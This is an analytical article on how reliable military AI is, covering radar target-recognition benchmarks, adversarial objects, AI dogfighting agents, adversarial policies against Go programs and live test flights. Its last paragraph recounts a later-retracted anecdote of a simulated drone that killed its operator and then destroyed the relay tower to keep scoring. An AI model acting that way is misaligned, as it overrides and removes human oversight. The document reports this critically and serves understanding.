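Engineers can measure a recognition network's error rate by showing it new pictures and counting the wrong answers. Researchers have done this for decades with radar pictures of military vehicles. Most public experiments use synthetic aperture radar, which an aircraft or satellite carries past a scene. The radar sends out microwaves, and a computer combines the echoes from successive points along the flight path into one picture. The radar works at night and through cloud, but a tank in its pictures looks little like a tank in a photograph. It appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by grainy echoes from the ground, which engineers call clutter. The bright points shift when the vehicle turns or when the radar's downward viewing angle, called the depression angle, changes.

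### Templates and learned filters

Automatic target recognition for this kind of radar took its classical form in 1993 at Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three stages. It first discarded the parts of a large picture that obviously held no target, then separated real targets from natural clutter among the remaining spots, and finally named the type of vehicle. For the first stage, engineers commonly wrote a statistical test for whether a spot is much brighter than its surroundings. The threshold rises where the surroundings are bright, which keeps the rate of false alarms roughly constant.

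In the last stage, a template matcher scores how closely a new picture resembles stored pictures of each vehicle type from many angles. It reports the best match, or "unknown" if even the best score falls below a set limit. If the limit is 0.7 and a picture scores 0.82 against a tank template and 0.55 against a truck template, the system reports a tank. An engineer can overlay the picture on the tank template to see which bright points agree. Model matching instead uses a three-dimensional description of the vehicle to calculate the echoes it should produce at a given angle. Either method can go wrong when the vehicle carries unfamiliar equipment or is half under a tree. Zhou and colleagues say that the hand-designed methods of this period did much better than earlier ones under controlled conditions, but depended heavily on expert knowledge and adapted poorly.

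A convolutional network learns its own patterns. It uses filters, which are small grids of weights, perhaps five pixels by five. The program lays each filter over every patch of the picture, multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results. The sums form a map of where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Because each filter uses the same 25 weights across the whole picture, a layer of 32 filters needs only 800 weights, compared with 10 million in the first layer of the depot's sentry. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, which lets them respond to larger patterns.

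Each filter in the first layer is a kind of small template. An engineer builds a template from a picture of the vehicle, whereas training shapes a filter into whatever pattern reduces the error, whether or not that pattern belongs to the vehicle.

### What 99% on MSTAR measured

The standard test of these networks is MSTAR, a set of radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. Researchers usually train on pictures taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on pictures taken at 15°. Networks have scored about 99% on this test for several years, and Zhou and colleagues consider it nearly saturated. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

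A larger change of angle lowers the score, and how much depends on the method. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2025) compared shifts of 2° and 13°. When he left one radar model's weights unchanged and matched new pictures to their nearest labelled neighbours, its score fell from 98.7% at 2° to 77.3% at 13°. When he retrained all its weights for the task, it fell only from 99.6% to 94.1%. MSTAR also allows tests on altered versions of the same vehicle. Liu and colleagues report that many methods have reached peak performance on those tests too, and on some of the angle tests.

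The more serious doubt is whether the networks rely on the ground around the vehicles. Most of the public MSTAR pictures come from one grassy location, and the background clutter differs slightly from one vehicle type to the next, in much the same way in the training and test pictures. A network can therefore learn to identify a vehicle type from the grass around it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks did this, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it.

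Li and colleagues measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter each contributed to a network's score for the correct vehicle. In a simplified example with only two regions, the score is 0 with the whole picture blanked out, 4 with only the ground visible, 5 with only the vehicle, and 10 with both. Revealing the ground first adds 4 points, and revealing it after the vehicle adds 5. The average is 4.5, so the ground accounts for 45% of the final score of 10. Across the eight networks tested with all three regions, clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the measured contribution. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied most on clutter, which contributed 50%, compared with 27% for the vehicle itself.

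The researchers then adjusted the pictures so that the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle no longer revealed the vehicle's type. This reduced the contribution of clutter, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture. An engineer who removes one such clue may therefore leave another in place.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR pictures with the vehicle cut out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that saw only the central square containing the vehicle scored 98.5%. The surrounding ground is therefore enough for a fairly high score, but a network can also score highly without it.

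Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of picture, so that result alone does not prove that a network trained on whole pictures uses the ground. Li and colleagues' measurements supply the missing evidence, as does an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarises. Belloni and colleagues blanked out the ground in pictures shown to a network already trained on whole pictures, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that fall may have come from the blanking itself, since the network had never seen a vehicle surrounded by zero-valued pixels.

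The problem also predates deep learning in this field. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter common to the training and test pictures. The problem therefore comes partly from the pictures. Hughes, a legal researcher who has written on deep learning in targeting, warns more generally that such algorithms can appear to work as intended when they do not.

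### New scenes, new angles and larger models

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A radar on a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, from sandy ground to a city, at four depression angles. In some of the benchmark's tests, one condition differs between training and use. Inkawhich ran the same tests on large pretrained models, often called foundation models. These models first learn general visual patterns from many unlabelled pictures, and engineers then adapt them to a task with a smaller labelled set.

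The table gives each study's best accuracy, in per cent, under each change. Guessing would score 2.5%. The last two columns are for two versions of Inkawhich's own model, one of which had been trained on unlabelled pictures from ATRNet-STAR before he adapted it.

| Difference between training and test | Networks in the original benchmark | Air Force model, collection unseen | Air Force model, collection seen without labels |
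|---|---|---|---|
| None intended | 96.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6 | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| Depression angle (15° to 30–60°) | 43.1 | 46.7 | 63.8 |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0 | 36.6 | 66.0 |
| Scene (simple to cluttered) | 33.6 | 27.1 | 47.6 |

Changing the frequency band reduces accuracy only slightly, but changing the viewpoint or scene cuts it by more than half in most cases. Larger models have improved on the earlier networks, but mainly where the earlier networks already did well. On new scenes, Inkawhich's model did worse than the best of the original networks until he added pictures from the collection itself.

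Shaya's last column also needs careful reading, because the model had probably already seen most of the pictures in the scene test, without labels, during training. By his account, the standard test and the scene test divide the same pictures in two different ways. The model's unlabelled training pictures were the training portion of the standard test, a random 70% of the whole. An air force might give a model a similar preview by collecting unlabelled pictures of an area in advance, but it could not do this for a place it had not yet flown over.

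This kind of overlap is a wider problem. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 models related to radar imagery and warned that data shared between pretraining and testing may distort results. They also noted that large public sets of labelled radar images are scarce and that models generalise poorly across sensors and regions. One recent model, *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), learned from 17 radar datasets, including 68,091 images from ATRNet-STAR. Training on more datasets makes it harder to find a public test that is new to the model.

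Shaya examined why networks perform so much worse in new scenes. A network that scored 96.8% in its training scenes scored 22.8% in new ones. With the surroundings blanked out in both training and testing, the score in new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore been misleading, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Trees and buildings also hide parts of a vehicle or add echoes on top of it. The visible square measured 80 pixels a side, while the typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45, so a good deal of ground remained in view. The experiment therefore shows that background contributes to the failure, but not exactly how much.

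Pretraining on radar pictures did not stop the model from relying on parts of the picture other than the vehicle. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, the predecessor of the model just mentioned, and it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the other network on pictures with the vehicle removed. The two scored almost equally on whole pictures, so the standard test would not have revealed the difference. Shaya's single-author preprint tested only one model of each kind, and another training method might narrow the gap.

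The angle experiments offer some help with prediction. With 230 training pictures per vehicle type throughout, Shaya found an average accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading those pictures over more angles did not improve accuracy. Because a system usually has data on its own viewing angle, engineers could use such figures to estimate how often it will be wrong, even if they cannot explain any of its answers. They could also have it refer a picture to a human analyst when the nearest training angle is far from the viewing angle.

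These experiments do not show that older methods would cope better, because Liu and colleagues, Inkawhich and Shaya compared learned systems with one another, not with a template matcher on the same new scenes. Some of the better results in new scenes came from networks with added structure. One network, which was also trained to outline the vehicle, scored 33.6%, and another, which used a graph of the vehicle's reflecting points, scored 29.7%. The graph-based network did poorly when the angle or frequency changed, so engineers would have to know which change to expect.

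### Confident wrong answers

A classifier usually reports a confidence along with its answer. In the common method, the program raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 5 for a tank, 2 for a truck and 1 for a car become 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. The exact shares always add up to 100%, even if the vehicle in the picture isn't on the list. A picture of a tractor would still receive shares for tank, truck and car, and one of them might well be 94%.

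Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program to the news outlet Defense One, which published the story in December 2021 as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. At first the program worked with a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting viewpoint. Engineers then switched it to a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

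The 90% was the program's own confidence, though people sometimes retell this as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The article gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, only the remark that the program performed well. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can attribute the failure to the angle alone. The account is an official's anecdote, not a published study with a count of pictures and a method that others could check. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

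Shaya's experiments reproduce a similar failure under controlled conditions. He trained networks to recognise 40 vehicle types but left out pictures of 10 of them at the angle used for testing, as might happen if an armed force had never photographed certain vehicles from above. When the nearest training pictures of those 10 types were 45° away, the networks identified only 9% of the missing vehicles correctly, compared with 22% when all 40 types were missing at that angle. Including the other 30 types reduced accuracy because the networks seem to have learned that anything seen from that angle belonged to one of those 30. They assigned 90% of the missing vehicles' pictures to one of these types. They recognised the 30 types themselves fairly well, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

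Figures from systems in service are rarer. Military Times reports that Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe older software than today's, but they fit the laboratory pattern of a large difference between favourable and unfavourable conditions that the average does not show.

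### Objects altered to mislead

The failures described so far were unintentional. Researchers also study adversarial examples, which are pictures or objects deliberately altered so that a network misidentifies them although a person would not. This is easier to do with a stored picture, such as the lion that a network labelled a library, than with a physical object, which has to mislead the network from many distances and angles and in changing light.

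Some physical objects can be altered or made so that networks misidentify them in photographs and video. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues reported that a road sign with stickers on it misled a classifier in every test picture taken indoors and in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. In the same year Athalye and colleagues described a printed toy turtle that a network labelled a rifle in 82% of photographs and a turtle in only 2%. In 2017, however, Lu and colleagues had found that networks read most pictures of altered stop signs correctly when the distance and angle varied. In 2022 Du and colleagues showed that patterns on or beside parked cars could make a detector considerably less effective on overhead pictures taken outdoors, though weather, lighting and distance made this harder.

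These effects are large, and at least some persist outdoors. But each figure was measured with a particular network and object, and the researchers had often developed the object with that network in mind. None of the figures can be used as a failure rate for a weapon. Zhou and colleagues list adversarial changes and electronic interference among the unsolved problems of radar recognition.

Older forms of deception in war, such as a wooden tank, may fool both a template matcher and a human observer. An object can now mislead a neural network while looking to a person like an ordinary sign or toy, so a commander who inspects the scene may have no way to foresee the mistake.

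### When most vehicles are not targets

Even a recogniser that performs exactly as tested can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one surveys an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets. It detects 95% of the targets and wrongly raises an alarm for 2% of the other vehicles. That gives

true detections: 0.95 × 100 = 95

false detections: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 32%

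About two in three alarms are false. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, perhaps because the weather is worse than in the tests, the system makes 495 false detections and only 16% of its alarms are correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the system could raise no more than 10 false alarms among 9,900 vehicles, a rate of about 0.1%.

The same recogniser would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of targets and other vehicles. At the original 2%, about 98% of its alarms would be right, although only the mixture of vehicles has changed. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the 10,000 vehicles. The issue doesn't arise in MSTAR's standard test, because every picture shows one of the ten listed vehicles.

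If a second recogniser had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently of the first, passing the 293 alarms through it would leave about 90 true detections and 4 false ones. But two networks trained on the same pictures may both have learned the gravel, in which case the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A person who checks the same poor picture under time pressure may not be very independent either.

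### From still pictures to a moving weapon

An image benchmark can show, without a flight test, that a recogniser is not ready. For example, a network that correctly identifies only a third of the vehicles in new scenes should not select targets there. Benchmarks also let engineers change one condition at a time over tens of thousands of pictures, which is not possible on a firing range. Shaya's comparisons show how much engineers can learn from this.

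A good test score is harder to reproduce on a weapon in flight. In the standard vehicle classification tests, someone has already found the vehicle and cropped the picture around it, while a weapon has to find the vehicle itself. A weapon also takes many pictures of a vehicle, which should help. If a network is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine pictures is right 98% of the time. But nine pictures of the same truck on the same gravel are not independent. If the gravel causes an error, the network may get all nine wrong.

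The weapon's own movement also changes the angle at which it views a target. From a height of 1,000 metres, a vehicle 3.7 kilometres away along the ground appears at a depression angle of 15°. The angle increases to 45° at one kilometre and 60° at 580 metres. In Shaya's tests, a network trained only at 15° scored 55% at 30°, 41% at 45° and 22% at 60°. A recogniser with the same weakness would become less reliable as the weapon came closer.

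A weapon that mistakes a truck for a tank may turn towards the truck, so that the real tank leaves its field of view. Engineers can't measure this closed-loop effect with a fixed set of pictures. They have to run the recogniser and the policy together, in a simulator or in flight.

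## Reinforcement learning in simulated and real flight

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated dogfights, which are fights between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Eight teams had each built a program to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The simulator supplied the opponent's exact position, so the trials tested how the programs acted without requiring them to recognise anything. The programs flew in a closed loop, where every turn changed the next situation for both aircraft.

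### The simulator and its scoring

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a series of practice opponents, described in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The simplest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A better one followed written rules, such as slowing sharply when an opponent closed in from behind, so that the opponent would overshoot. The best had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. According to Pope and colleagues, whose Lockheed Martin team came second, the teams' entries ranged from rule-based systems to networks that had learned the whole task. *AI Versus Ace* notes that the contest rules did not allow programs to learn during the tournament, so every learned entry competed as a frozen model.

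Fifty times per simulated second, a program received the state of both aircraft and set its own controls. A fight could last 300 seconds, which allowed 15,000 decisions. No bullets flew. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it kept its nose pointed at it to within about one degree, from between 500 and 3,000 feet away, at this rate:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

An aircraft 1,000 feet away therefore did damage four times as fast as one 2,500 feet away. An aircraft that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost the fight.

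The learned programs did not have to keep the aircraft stable. An F-16's airframe does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*), so a conventional flight control system constantly corrects it. Pilots and the programs in the trials only send requests to that system. This probably made learning much easier. The worst results that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for imitation concerned unstable physical systems, and here conventional software had already removed the instability.

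### Training a two-level pilot

The simulator gave a reward only for damage. An untrained policy almost never points the aircraft's nose within a degree of a turning opponent, so it would hardly ever have received a reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore used advice from fighter pilots to add rewards for facing the opponent and closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low or letting the opponent take aim.

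They used different mixtures of these rewards to train three policies. One tried to reach the area behind the opponent where the opponent cannot shake off a pursuer. The "aggressive shooter" earned more for shots at close range, while the "conservative shooter" earned the same at any range and so tended to hold a position where it could keep scoring. The team then froze all three policies and trained another network, the selector, to choose among them ten times a second. Training took up to a month for each policy and up to a week for the selector. The opponents included about thirty other programs, and the system more often picked those the agent had trouble beating.

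No single policy was best in every situation. For example, the aggressive shooter did better in head-on starts, and the first policy did better from neutral positions. The full agent fought 100 rounds against each of three test opponents, all built by the same team. It won 62 to 65 rounds against each opponent and lost 15 to 26. At the trials it finished second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

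The record of the selector's choices partly explains the aircraft's behaviour. An investigator can look up which policy was in control at each moment and can say, for example, that the aircraft broke off an attack because the selector had switched to the conservative shooter. The record does not show why the selector switched. It also does not show why the aircraft then made a particular turn, because each of the three policies is a network with 12,288 hidden units.

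Pope and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that a frozen network gives identical outputs for identical inputs. When they ran the same network in the same software on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about one millionth. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently but had not confirmed it. These differences compounded fifty times a second, so the simulated aircraft followed increasingly different paths from one run to the other, and some fights that should have been identical ended with a different winner. To address this, the team cut the network's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two during training. Such small differences probably have little effect on the average win rate, but they can make a prediction about a particular fight wrong.

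### Heron's head-on attacks

Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, won the tournament. It beat Boeing's Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent turned towards the opponent as soon as a fight began, flew straight at it while scoring hits, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the agent sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent, and that it had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs.

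Pilots found the head-on attacks strange. Fighter pilots told the Georgia Tech team, which came sixth, that the way to win a dogfight is to get behind the opponent and stay there. GTRI (2020), the team's institute, describes head-on shots as difficult and not typical of pilots. American training rules also require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart, partly because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe has no term for debris and gives more points for hits at closer range. Someone who studied the formula could have predicted that head-on attacks would score well if the aim was good enough, but it would have been much harder to predict that training would produce such good aim.

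Lockheed's team could partly explain its defeat. Its agent achieved 7% more shots than Heron's but took them from farther away, and it broke off attacks inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. Many fights ended with Heron's aircraft almost destroyed. Pope and colleagues suspect two of their own choices. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten when training the shooters, to give them more practice in firing, and this rewarded patience. They had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so the agent could not respond when the opponent was nearly destroyed. They reached this explanation by comparing recorded fights with what they remembered of the training, without interpreting the network's weights. They published no retrained agent that would confirm it.

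Heron's agent then fought an F-16 instructor with the call sign "Banger", who wore a virtual-reality headset. It won all five fights without being hit. The agent was frozen, so it could not learn from him. He started with standard tactics, then tried to learn how the agent flew, and lasted longer each time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. In the last fight he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight. Five fights are too few to tell whether he would eventually have found a way to counter the agent.

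The magazine describes adjustments at a "nanosecond level", but a Heron engineer quoted by Aviation Today (2020) said the program controlled the aircraft about ten times a second. He thought this relatively slow rate helped by making the flying smoother. Exact information probably mattered more than speed. The programs received the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn without sensor noise. At 3,000 feet, a one-degree error would have misplaced the opponent by about 52 feet, which could have spoiled the aim. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic. The pilot was also using unfamiliar equipment, and GTRI suggests that the result might have been different in a setting that pilots train in.

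*AI Versus Ace* reports that the agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat, but each dogfight would then have lasted a tenth of a second. The figures agree if the 4 billion were individual decisions, made at ten a second.

The trials showed that reinforcement learning can produce excellent close-range flying and shooting under fixed rules with exact information, but they covered a narrow part of air combat. *BVR Gym* (2024), a simulator for fights beyond visual range, describes such fights as the most effective type today, and much in them depends on finding the opponent. DARPA (2020) also announced beforehand that the trials were about increasing trust in AI, whoever won, an aim that gives organisers less reason to search for conditions in which the winner fails.

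### Older automated pilots

Researchers have worked on automated air combat since the 1950s. Some wrote rules for each situation. Others used game theory, in which a program lists a few manoeuvres for each side and calculates how every combination would turn out. Suppose that turning left scores 3 or −2, depending on the opponent's reply, while climbing scores 1 or 0. A program designed to avoid the worst outcome will climb, because its lowest possible score is then 0 rather than −2, and anyone with the table of scores can see why it made that choice. But the calculation grows quickly as manoeuvres are added, and Pope and colleagues note that many of these methods had to use simplified models of the aircraft or the fight to finish in a reasonable time.

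Fuzzy logic lets written rules treat a condition as partly true. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) gives the rule "IF enemy in pursuit AND close, perform jink", where a jink is a sudden evasive turn. The program rates each condition between 0 and 1. If "in pursuit" rates 0.9 and "close" rates 0.6, the combined condition gets the lower value, 0.6, and the aircraft jinks if the threshold is 0.5. Engineers can use a search program to tune such ratings and rules against simulated opponents. The resulting rules are partly learned, but people can still read them.

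In 2016 Ernest and colleagues reported that a fuzzy system tuned in this way had defeated a weapons-school graduate in an Air Force simulation. A program could therefore beat an expert pilot in a simulator before the AlphaDogfight Trials and without a deep network. The two simulations and their rules differed, so these victories do not show which method is stronger. Even within the trials, the ranking does not isolate the effect of learning, because the teams also differed in staff, computers and ideas.

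Gorton and colleagues, who work at Norway's defence research establishment, write that the hand-written programs flying opposing aircraft in pilot training behave so predictably that instructors have to control many of their actions manually to give trainees useful practice. An air force wants its own pilots and commanders, but not the enemy, to be able to foresee what its aircraft will do. They also note that the reasons for an action are only implicit in a neural network, which makes its behaviour harder for either side to predict.

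### Strong players that lose to weak ones

Banger had five attempts against a frozen opponent. Researchers in other fields have studied what happens when a second learning program makes thousands of attempts. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used pairs of simulated humanoid robots that had learned simple contests, such as one trying to run past the other. They froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent solely to beat it, using less than 3% as much training as the frozen policy had received.

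The new opponents won reliably without becoming good at the contest. In the running game, the opponent fell to the ground and lay in an odd posture, and the runner usually stumbled without being touched. The opponent won 86% of these games. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time, so it was seeing the posture, rather than any physical obstacle, that had disrupted the runner's policy. Normal opponents had never adopted such postures during training.

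Players much stronger than these fairly crude robots can also be vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat that opponent easily. It won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. A strong amateur on the research team then learned the approach and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

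The weakness was hard to repair even after researchers knew about it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence, including further training on the troublesome positions and a different type of network. Some protected the program against known attacks, but none held up against new opponents trained to beat the improved versions. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. Go should be a favourable case for the defence, because its rules never change and both players see the whole board.

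A learned player's high win rate therefore reflects its results against the kinds of opponent it has met, and may be a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent that prepares specifically for it. Heron's 213 kills came against seven other teams' programs and the organisers' own. Nobody has published a similar attack on an AlphaDogfight agent, and an air fight might allow fewer such traps than Go. The Go researchers could also play against their targets as often as they liked, which an enemy could do only with a captured system, a copy or a close imitation. Human pilots have exploitable habits too. Banger said that the agent had benefited from his trained habits, but he changed his tactics between fights.

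### From the simulator to the machine

A policy that is excellent in a simulator may perform badly on a real aircraft, because the simulator slightly misrepresents details such as the aircraft's weight, the airflow and the delay before a motor responds. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Pope and colleagues left this problem for future work.

One way to narrow it is to train in many slightly different simulators, a method that Tobin and colleagues introduced for robot vision in 2017 under the name "domain randomisation". Training then maximises the average return over all of them. Suppose a racing drone can cut a corner or take it wide. Cutting it earns 10 points if the motors respond promptly and −30 if they lag, because the drone crashes. Going wide always earns 6. In a single simulator with prompt motors, the best policy cuts the corner. If the motors lag in one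 simulator out of five, cutting the corner earns on average

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

and the best policy goes wide. The drone is now safe with slow motors, but if the real motors turn out to be prompt, it gives up 4 points at every corner. The method also covers only the variations that someone thought to include.

Engineers can instead correct the simulator with measurements. If the simulator predicts that a command will accelerate the drone at 20 metres per second squared, but recordings from real flights show 18.5, they add a correction of −1.5 for similar conditions and train the policy further. This avoids the unnecessary caution, but the correction is reliable only near the speeds and manoeuvres in the recordings.

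Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used such corrections for Swift, a racing drone described in *Nature* in 2023. One network found the corners of the gates in the camera picture. A conventional program combined the corner positions with motion sensor data to estimate the drone's position. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, chose the thrust and rate of turn. The researchers flew the real drone on the track, measured how its position estimates and movements differed from the simulator's, and built those differences into the training.

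Swift raced against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. If each race had been a coin toss, Swift would still have won 15 or more about 21% of the time. The score is therefore better evidence that Swift was roughly as good as the champions than that it was superior. Of its ten defeats, four followed collisions with the opponent and four followed collisions with a gate. In the other two, it was slower. Swift had trained for this particular track, and its makers acknowledged that a change in lighting could cause its vision to fail. They also noted that the human pilots could carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

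Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared learned control of racing drones with conventional optimal control, which calculates a path and then follows it. The learned policy was faster. The researchers concluded that it had the better objective, because it was trained directly to pass the gates quickly, while the conventional method had to follow its planned path even when the drone no longer matched the plan.

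In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. According to the university, it used a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 kilometres per hour, and its network sent commands straight to the motors. This test was harder than Swift's in that outside organisers ran the event. At the next championship, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone in a best-of-nine match. Even on a fixed course with marked gates, whether the human or the machine wins can change from one event to the next.

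### A learned pilot in a real F-16

DARPA and the US Air Force moved from simulated F-16s to a real one in December 2022. The aircraft, the X-62A, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft types. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests for two programmes between 1 and 16 December. Agents fought simulated opponents at close range in one programme and a simulated opponent beyond visual range in the other.

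DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were. The engineers used the flight data to correct the agents and the aircraft models, and AFRL says one team could fly new versions within hours. The Swift team had used the same remedy on a much smaller machine. DARPA had planned to test the agents on small aircraft first but skipped that stage.

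In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for two weeks, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to head-on passes, at up to 1,200 miles per hour and within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. Defense News reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between agents, and they never had to take over. In the Air Force's own statement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) makes the slightly narrower claim that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Officials declined to say how often the X-62A won, and said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely.

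The flights show that policies trained largely in simulation can control a full-size fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft, and that engineers can make such policies respect limits. According to Defense News, the agents that had beaten pilots in simulation had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that protect the aircraft from damage. In the real flights, the aircraft came no closer than about 2,000 feet, compared with 100 feet in Heron's closest simulated passes. Without the win rates, one cannot tell how much the new limits reduced the agents' fighting ability.

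Kohler writes that the dogfights served to "successfully prove" that the safe use of such AI is possible in aerospace. Twenty-one flights are too few to support a strong claim about safety. If one unchanged system needed a pilot to take over in 13% of flights, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover. These flights also tested different versions, because several organisations supplied agents and the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way. Each change may have been an improvement, but it also made the earlier flights weaker evidence about the version that flew next.

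The agents also kept one of their main advantages from the simulator. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that the X-62A's agents received the data they needed about the opponent directly, instead of working it out from sensors. The opponent's state might be described by fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's sensors can produce megabits per second, with false alarms and gaps. He adds that the aircraft did not deal with real-world sensors, a contested environment or uncooperative adversaries. The flights therefore did not test whether an agent could fight an opponent that it had to find and track for itself. Two successor programmes aim to add uncertainty and operational sensors.

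Flights like these are also expensive. According to Search, DARPA's progress took tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of experts and years of work on specialised equipment. Each team had to go through software simulation and then hardware simulation before it flew. DARPA's *ACE* page says that the demonstrations continued in 2024. AFRL describes the X-62A as a stage between digital tests and final validation flights on uncrewed aircraft. Cost alone will limit how many surprises engineers can find in real flight, so they will have to look for most of them in simulation, where it is easiest to give the agents unrealistically good information.

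### Company announcements

In June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that Helsing's software, Centaur, had flown a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June, with a pilot on board. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D in scenarios beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The decision to fire remained with the pilot, so the aircraft was not acting as an autonomous weapon system, even though a learned policy was flying it.

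The companies said that the agent had worked with sensor data and from varying distances, speeds and angles. If so, the test went beyond the X-62A dogfights in an important way, because the earlier agents did not have to handle imperfect information. But the companies did not report in their announcement how many engagements the agent won and lost, or what mistakes it made. The announcement is good evidence that the flights took place, since Saab could hardly have invented flights by its own fighter, but weak evidence of how well Centaur would fight or how closely people could predict its actions.

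In February 2026, General Atomics reported that software from Collins Aerospace had flown on its YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, and carried out commands from an operator on the ground. The main point was that one company's software could run on another's aircraft. This matters for buying and updating such aircraft, but it does not show how much of the software's behaviour was learned or how the software would behave in a fight.

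Alarming claims about military AI need as much scrutiny as favourable ones. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator, who sometimes refused it permission to attack. After engineers penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied having run such a simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

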